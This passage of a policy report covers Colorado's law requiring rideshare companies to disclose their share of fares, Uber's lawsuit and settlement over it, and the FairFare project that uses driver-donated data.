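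Uber sued, arguing that the law violated its right to free speech. A federal judge refused to block the law, and it took effect in February 2025. Rostain reports in *The Untapped Potential of Rideshare Take Rate Disclosure Requirements* that Uber then removed passengers' option to tip during a ride and blamed the law, although the law did not require this. In November, Uber moved to drop the case after settling with the state on undisclosed terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Settles Challenge to Colorado Driver Pay Disclosure Law* (2025).

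A research grant paid for FairFare, and drivers donated their data. The project depends on Argyle, which did not provide the passenger prices needed to study Lyft, and some drivers remain wary of sharing their records. Colorado's law shifts much of the work to the companies and gives the state some power over them. The Colorado General Assembly (2024) estimated that the law would cost the labour department about $196,000 in the first year, and set fines of up to $100 per violation and damages of up to $1,000 for a driver or customer. The companies must also give the state data twice a year, according to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy's *Building on Colorado’s Success*. The FairFare researchers also want regular public reports, and say that Chicago publishes its rideshare data for about $65,000 a year. Colorado's law can force Uber to reveal its share of a fare, but it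 doesn't limit that share or set minimum pay for drivers.
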